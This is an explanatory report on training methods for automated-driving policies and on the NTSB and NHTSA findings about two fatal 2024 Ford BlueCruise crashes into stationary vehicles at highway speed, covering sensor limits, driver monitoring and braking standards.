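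| Method | Crossing: collided | Crossing: passed | Crossing: stuck | Cut-in: collided | Cut-in: passed | Cut-in: stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay the recording | 45% | 55% | 0% | 42% | 58% | 0% |
| Start from a random moment | 12% | 49% | 39% | 35% | 50% | 15% |
| Start from the unfamiliar behaviour | 0% | 82% | 18% | 6% | 81% | 13% |

The policy in the second row avoided most collisions at crossings but got stuck in 39% of runs, which supports the objection about caution. Choosing the starting moment by unfamiliarity reduced this to 18%, with no collisions. The researchers conclude that their method prevents excessive caution, but getting stuck that often is still a noticeable drawback.

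The starting point of a training scene matters because a driver usually takes over after the policy has made its mistake. When Zhou and colleagues started the scene at the takeover, the policy hardly improved. Likewise, if a driver took over 9 seconds into the highway standstill scene, the truck would already be too close to stop, and an episode that began there could not teach the policy to brake in time.

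The method might have trouble recognising either highway scene. In one second, a car pulling away at 2 m/s² moves only 1 m, so a car that stays stopped may fall within the forecast's normal spread. A speeding driver who holds a steady 55 m/s could be easy to predict from the previous second. In both cases, the program might discard the takeover as having no cause. The method also mistakenly flagged 7.5% of ordinary frames. Considering only objects within 20 m cut this to 0.3%, but the truck covers 20 m in less than a second and has to react to the stopped car from at least 100 m away.

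### Asking an expert during training

Abouelazm and colleagues use uncertainty while the policy is learning. Their agent drives through simulated intersections without traffic lights, using a camera and a laser scanner. When its uncertainty is high compared with recent values, it follows an expert for several steps and learns from the result. The expert is CARLA's rule-based driver, which has complete information about the surrounding traffic and is not available to the agent after training.

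The best version followed the expert for five steps and then drove alone for at least five, with advice in at most half of the training steps. These are the success rates on new intersections with heavy traffic and with the most traffic the simulator allowed:

| Training | Heavy traffic | Maximum traffic |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 67% | 55% |
| Advice one step at a time, up to 50% of steps | 67% | 53% |
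| Advice for five steps, up to 50% of steps | 74% | 61% |
| Advice for five steps, up to 75% of steps | 64% | 47% |

Advice for single steps did not help, probably because the agent never experienced a complete manoeuvre. Too much advice made the agent perform worse than no advice did, which the researchers attribute to dependence on the expert. Each version was trained three times, and the gain of 5 to 7 percentage points is about as large as the variation between runs, so it is promising but not certain.

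The agent compares its uncertainty with its own recent values rather than a fixed limit. With a cut-off at the 90th percentile, it would ask for help in roughly one state in ten even if every state were familiar. If everything suddenly became unfamiliar, the cut-off would soon rise too. This works for distributing limited advice, but it would be a poor alarm on the road. The agent can also ask only about situations that occur in its simulator, so on the 2020 highway it would never have asked about a car that stays stopped.

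### Self-play and generated traffic

Self-play may produce difficult traffic without developers having to list the situations, because each copy of the policy must respond to other copies that make mistakes and change their behavior as they learn. Developers can also generate random scenes, as Abouelazm and colleagues did by varying the speeds, sizes and lane positions of the other vehicles.

Each method's settings determine whether it would produce the two highway scenes. With the truck study's reward, every copy would get more reward for driving than for standing still, so few would stay stopped once they had learned to drive. If the simulator limited every copy to 25 m/s, none could reach 55 m/s. Unskilled copies would cause many accidents early in training, but the truck study ended an episode as soon as the truck crashed. If a self-play simulator did the same, training would never include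 the traffic jam after an accident. Both scenes would enter the training distribution if the simulator left crashed vehicles on the road and gave some copies a higher speed limit and a stronger reward for speed.

There is not yet direct evidence that training on generated traffic would be enough to make a policy stop in time behind a stationary car at highway speed, or wait for a speeding driver to pass. Zhou and colleagues generated scenes of city crossings and cut-ins, and Abouelazm and colleagues generated intersections. The self-play policy that Distelzweig and colleagues tested drove mostly in urban scenes.

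## Stopped vehicles and speeding drivers on real highways

Public crash records rarely show why a car's software failed. Investigators can often recover the car's speed, its braking and some of its sensor data, but they seldom learn which scenes the developers used to train each component. The crashes described here therefore show that stopped vehicles and excessive speed are real hazards for automated driving, but not that a learned policy failed because its training lacked such a scene.

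The best-documented cases are two crashes in early 2024, in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles at highway speed, killing three people. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined both in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Both cars were using BlueCruise, Ford's partial driving automation. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact.

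### How BlueCruise treats a stationary vehicle

BlueCruise combines adaptive cruise control, which sets the car's speed and following distance, with a system that keeps the car centred in its lane. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel only on highways Ford has approved, at up to 80 mph. They must watch the road the whole time and take over if the automation fails.

Two collision-avoidance systems run alongside BlueCruise. One warns the driver of a hazard ahead, and the other is automatic emergency braking.

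Ford designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph (29 m/s). A vehicle counts as stationary if the sensors have never detected it moving. The restriction therefore applies to a car that was already stopped when it came into range, like the one in the 2020 simulation, but not to a car that stops while the Ford is tracking it.

Ford's reason was the risk of false alarms. At long range, the sensors can more easily mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped vehicle, and needless sudden braking could endanger the traffic behind. The complaints about needless braking in Daimler trucks show that this risk is real. But a car needs about twice the distance to stop at 65 mph as at 45 mph, so Ford's cruise control does not respond to stationary vehicles at the speeds where they are hardest to avoid.

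Automatic emergency braking has no such cut-off, but it needs a detection confidence of 5 on a scale from 0 to 5, based on combined camera and radar data. In the 2020 study, by contrast, the truck braked hard when no action met the ensemble's certainty threshold. Ford's rating concerns an object on the road, while the ensemble's disagreement concerns the value of an action. In both cases, the designers had to decide what the vehicle should do when certainty is low. Ford chose to avoid needless braking, even though this means missing some real hazards.

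### San Antonio

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Honda CR-V was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. A Ford hit it from behind at 74.7 mph (33.4 m/s), and the Honda's driver died. The road was straight, dry and lit, and at least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on.

The Ford's driver had a clear line of sight to the Honda for 1,300 feet (396 m), or about 12 seconds. A car like this can typically brake at about 1 g (9.8 m/s²) on a dry road. At that rate, the Ford needed 57 m to stop, so the driver could have waited about 10 seconds before braking and still stopped in time.

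A Chevrolet ahead of the Ford had avoided the Honda by moving quickly into the right lane. Its driver saw the crash in her mirror 5 to 15 seconds later, according to her varying estimates. The NTSB concluded that the Chevrolet was not directly in front of the Ford, so this was not a "cut-out", in which a vehicle changes lanes and suddenly reveals a stopped one.

Investigators don't know what the Ford's forward sensors detected, because the module that should have saved this information recorded nothing from the crash. Other modules showed that emergency braking was switched on but the car never requested it. The sensors may have missed the Honda or detected it with too little confidence. Either way, the car was travelling too fast for its cruise control to respond to a stationary vehicle.

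### Philadelphia

About a week later, at 3:16 a.m., a Hyundai Elantra and a Toyota Prius were stopped in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. According to the police, the Prius had broken down and the Elantra's driver had stopped to help. A Ford hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph (32.4 m/s) in a work zone with a limit of 45 mph. The impact pushed the Elantra into the Prius, and both cars then struck a Toyota Corolla passing in the centre lane. The drivers of the two stopped cars died, one while standing outside his car and the other while getting out.

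This time the module saved the last two seconds before impact. The table shows which vehicle was ahead of the Ford, according to the combined camera and radar data.

| Time before impact | Vehicle registered ahead |
|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.8 s | Moving vehicle, 71 m ahead and about 5 m to the right |
| 1.6 to 0.6 s | None |
| 0.4 s | Stationary vehicle, 15 m ahead |
| 0.2 s | Stationary vehicle, 8 m ahead |

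The moving vehicle was probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars. The stationary one was the Elantra, but the confidence rating was 0, below the 5 that emergency braking requires.

The camera system reported no threat during those two seconds, although an image it saved one second before impact shows the Elantra about 30 m ahead. The NTSB thinks the late detection most likely came from radar alone. The car requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, but investigators don't know whether the driver received it.

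By the time the car detected the Elantra, it was too late for braking to prevent the crash. Immediate full braking over 15 m would have slowed the car only from 72 to about 61 mph.

The failure in Philadelphia came at an earlier stage than the one in the 2020 simulation. The simulator gave the truck the stopped car's correct position and speed from 200 m away, and the policy still braked too late. In Philadelphia, the software didn't register the stopped car as an obstacle until 15 m away, so even a policy that always braked for stopped cars would have failed with this information. The crash is evidence that recognising a stopped car at night is difficult, but not that a policy decides poorly when given correct data.

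The Genesis may also have hidden the stopped cars until shortly before the crash. The road itself allowed a view of at least 524 feet (160 m), a distance the Ford would cover in about 5 seconds at its speed. But the NTSB could not determine when the Genesis changed lanes, or whether this was a cut-out, because the module saved only two seconds of data.

Swerving was also risky. The driver of the Genesis avoided the stopped cars but lost control and hit the barriers on both sides of the road. If the Ford had moved right at the last moment, it might have hit the Corolla.

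### Tests that stopped below highway speed

The Mach-E had done well in the standard tests of collision warning and emergency braking. These were the highest speeds at which the main testing programmes had a car approach a stopped vehicle when Ford built the two cars:

| Programme | Highest test speed |
|---|---|
| US government, emergency braking | 25 mph |
| US government, collision warning | 45 mph |
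| Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, emergency braking | 25 mph |
| Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme | 50 mph |

A car's braking distance at 72 mph is about twice that at 50 mph and more than eight times that at 25 mph. Good results in these tests were therefore weak evidence of how well a car would perform in the conditions in San Antonio and Philadelphia. The truck's 100 test episodes in the 2020 study had a similar limitation.

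The NTSB concluded that the Fords' collision-avoidance systems probably could not handle the combination of a stationary vehicle, highway speed and darkness. Ford likewise told investigators that it did not expect the current generation of systems that combine radar and camera data to reach the confidence level needed to brake in such conditions.

The owner's manual doesn't mention that the cruise control ignores stationary vehicles above 65 mph. It states that vehicle detection works up to the car's top speed, though with limits at night, especially for unlit vehicles. It also warns that cruise control is not a collision-avoidance system.

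Some programmes have since raised their test speeds. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety now tests at up to 43 mph. Euro NCAP's October 2025 protocol includes tests in which a car under cruise control approaches a stationary vehicle at up to 130 km/h (81 mph), which covers the speeds of both crashes. However, its cut-out tests go only to 90 km/h (56 mph), and the vehicle revealed when the lead car changes lanes is moving.

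### Two inattentive drivers

The NTSB attributed both crashes mainly to the drivers. It concluded that they had enough opportunity to see the hazard and at least begin to avoid it.

The San Antonio driver was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. In the last 5 seconds before the crash, he looked at the road three times, for about 1 second in total and at most 0.4 seconds at a time. The car had warned him 29 and 8 seconds before the crash that he was not watching the road. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

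Even so, the driver-monitoring system rated him as attentive in the last 5 seconds. It raised an alert only after a driver had looked away for 5 seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. A driver could therefore look away for almost 5 seconds at a time, indefinitely, without an alert. At 75 mph, a car travels more than 160 m in 5 seconds.

To earn Euro NCAP's top rating, a system must detect when a driver looks away for a total of 10 seconds within a 30-second period, and only a 2-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver's glances would probably have triggered an alert from such a system before the crash.

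The NTSB estimated the Philadelphia driver's blood alcohol level at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, roughly twice the state's legal limit of 0.08. She had also used cannabis, which may have impaired her further. An image from the monitoring camera shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel.

The monitoring system classified the driver as watching the road, with high confidence. When investigators placed a test driver in the same position, looking at a phone, the system classified the test driver as looking through the windshield. Its camera faces the driver from the steering column, so it couldn't detect an object between the wheel and the windshield.

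Speed also reduced the time she had to react. From 72 mph, the Ford needed about 53 m to stop with full braking. An attentive driver with a clear view of 160 m would have had about 3 seconds to start braking, compared with almost 7 seconds at the 45 mph limit. The NTSB said that at 45 mph the collision-avoidance systems would also have been more likely to warn her earlier or reduce the severity of the crash.

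The technical failure still matters. In San Antonio, the NTSB named the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing cause. In Philadelphia, it named the driver's speed and Ford's poor integration of speed control with BlueCruise, but not the missed detection.

Partial automation relies on a person to notice what it misses, and people are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely fails. The NTSB found inattention and overreliance in all its earlier investigations of crashes with partial automation. On a trip that ended in a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that the automation was on.

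The Ford also gave the Philadelphia driver no reason to look up. It held its speed as it would on an empty road, and BlueCruise issued no warning in the last two seconds. An attentive driver would have had to notice the stopped cars unaided, then realise that the Ford would not brake.

### Similar reports from other Ford drivers

NHTSA, the federal vehicle-safety regulator, opened an inquiry in April 2024 because of the two fatal crashes. It confirmed early on that BlueCruise had been on immediately before both. It moved the inquiry to a more detailed stage in January 2025 and set out its findings in *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025). The inquiry covers about 129,000 Mach-Es from model years 2021 to 2024.

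NHTSA found that Ford's cruise control does not respond to stationary objects when the car is travelling at 62 mph or more, a slightly lower cut-off than the NTSB gives. Both Fords were travelling well above both cut-offs.

The regulator found four other crashes in which a Ford hit a stopped or slow vehicle, or another stationary object, in its lane. Two involved Mach-Es with BlueCruise, and two other models with a similar system that requires the driver's hands on the wheel. These crashes make it less likely that the fatal ones were freak events.

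In total, NHTSA identified 32 crashes and 2,004 reports of incidents without a crash. These crashes and reports involved a much larger group of vehicles than the Mach-E alone, and not all of them concerned stopped traffic. But many drivers complained that cruise control had not slowed for a stopped or slow vehicle ahead. They often described this as unexpected, and either they or the car's emergency system had to brake hard.

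These reports are allegations, and NHTSA concluded only that the limits on detecting stationary vehicles "appear to be factors" in the crashes and several similar near misses. NHTSA was still gathering evidence in June 2025, when it requested more technical details from Ford in *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025).

The number of reported crashes can't show how common the problem is, because manufacturers may not know about every crash. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from NTSB investigators. Its cars sent the company some driving data but didn't report whether an airbag had deployed.

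By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents involving partial automation to the regulator, about 85% of the total, while Ford had reported 35. The NTSB suspects that differences between the systems alone can't explain so large a gap. Tesla learned of 83% of its incidents from data its cars transmitted, so a company with better crash detection can appear to have a more dangerous system.

Even a reported crash may leave little evidence of what the automation did. US rules do not require cars to record when partial automation is on or what it detects. The NTSB has recommended that NHTSA require such recording, and that new cars with partial automation automatically notify their manufacturer of serious crashes.

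### The federal standard for automatic braking

In May 2024, NHTSA issued a standard that will require automatic emergency braking on all new light vehicles. Most must comply by 1 September 2029, according to the NTSB's March 2026 account. A car approaching a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph must avoid the collision, in darkness as well as daylight. Between 62 and about 90 mph, the brakes must activate before impact, but the standard doesn't specify how much they must slow the car.

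Both Fords were travelling so fast that the standard would have required them only to brake, not to avoid the crash. If the Philadelphia car had been travelling at the work zone's limit of 45 mph, the standard would have required it to stop in time.

Braking could save lives even when it doesn't prevent a crash. The NTSB calculated that a car at 62 mph would have to begin full braking at least 146 feet (45 m) before a stopped vehicle to avoid it. If the same car were going 74 mph and began braking at that distance, it would hit the vehicle at about 39 mph. In a study cited by the NTSB, the estimated risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision was about 76% for an impact at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph.

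But a manufacturer could comply even if its cars braked much later. A car traveling at 74 mph that started full braking only 15 m from a stopped vehicle would still hit it at about 63 mph. The NTSB therefore calls the benefit at these speeds speculative. The standard also applies only to light vehicles, so it would not cover the 16 m truck in the 2020 study.

For light vehicles, the standard requires a response to a stopped vehicle however the rest of the driving system was trained, so it at least addresses the most basic problem in the standstill scene. But emergency braking, like any separate collision check, can hide a weakness in the driving policy.

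### When the automated car is the one speeding

In Philadelphia, the speeding vehicle was the one with automation switched on. Its speed was within the range of ordinary traffic in the 2020 simulator, but it was dangerous here because the work zone had a limit of 20 m/s and two cars were stopped in it.

The Ford would also have been a hazard to anyone changing lanes. It was gaining about 12 m a second on a car driving at the limit in the centre lane, or 49 m during a four-second lane change. That is only slightly more than the fastest training car gained on the truck, so a policy with a reasonable safety margin might have handled the Ford but not the speeding car in the 2020 scene.

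When drivers keep their hands on the wheel, BlueCruise works at up to 113 mph (51 m/s), close to the speed of the car in that scene. The NTSB considers this limit clearly excessive because it is far above the speeds that emergency braking can handle.

Ford also offers a version of cruise control that adjusts to the speed limit, but drivers can use BlueCruise without it. The Philadelphia car's speed indicates that this feature was off. Even with it on, the driver could have set it to 20 mph above the limit, or 65 mph in the work zone. The NTSB recommended that Ford use stricter speed tolerances that account for traffic and road conditions. This would reduce the number of speeding cars that other vehicles encounter and give drivers who would otherwise speed more time to stop.

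The NTSB has also investigated crashes involving speeding cars that were not using automation. In Avenal, California, a drunk driver was travelling at more than 90 mph (40 m/s), and in North Las Vegas, a driver exceeded 100 mph (45 m/s). Both speeds are above the range in the truck's training traffic. These crashes show that such drivers exist, but not how often an automated vehicle will meet one or how it will respond.

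Evidence from driverless cars is also indirect. Other drivers appear to have caused most of the 78 Waymo crashes that Understanding AI reviewed, so they provide little evidence about whether a driverless car would pull out in front of a speeding one, as the truck did. Researchers would need to know how often it pulled out too soon and how often it waited for a fast car to pass, but crash reports leave out the times it waited safely.
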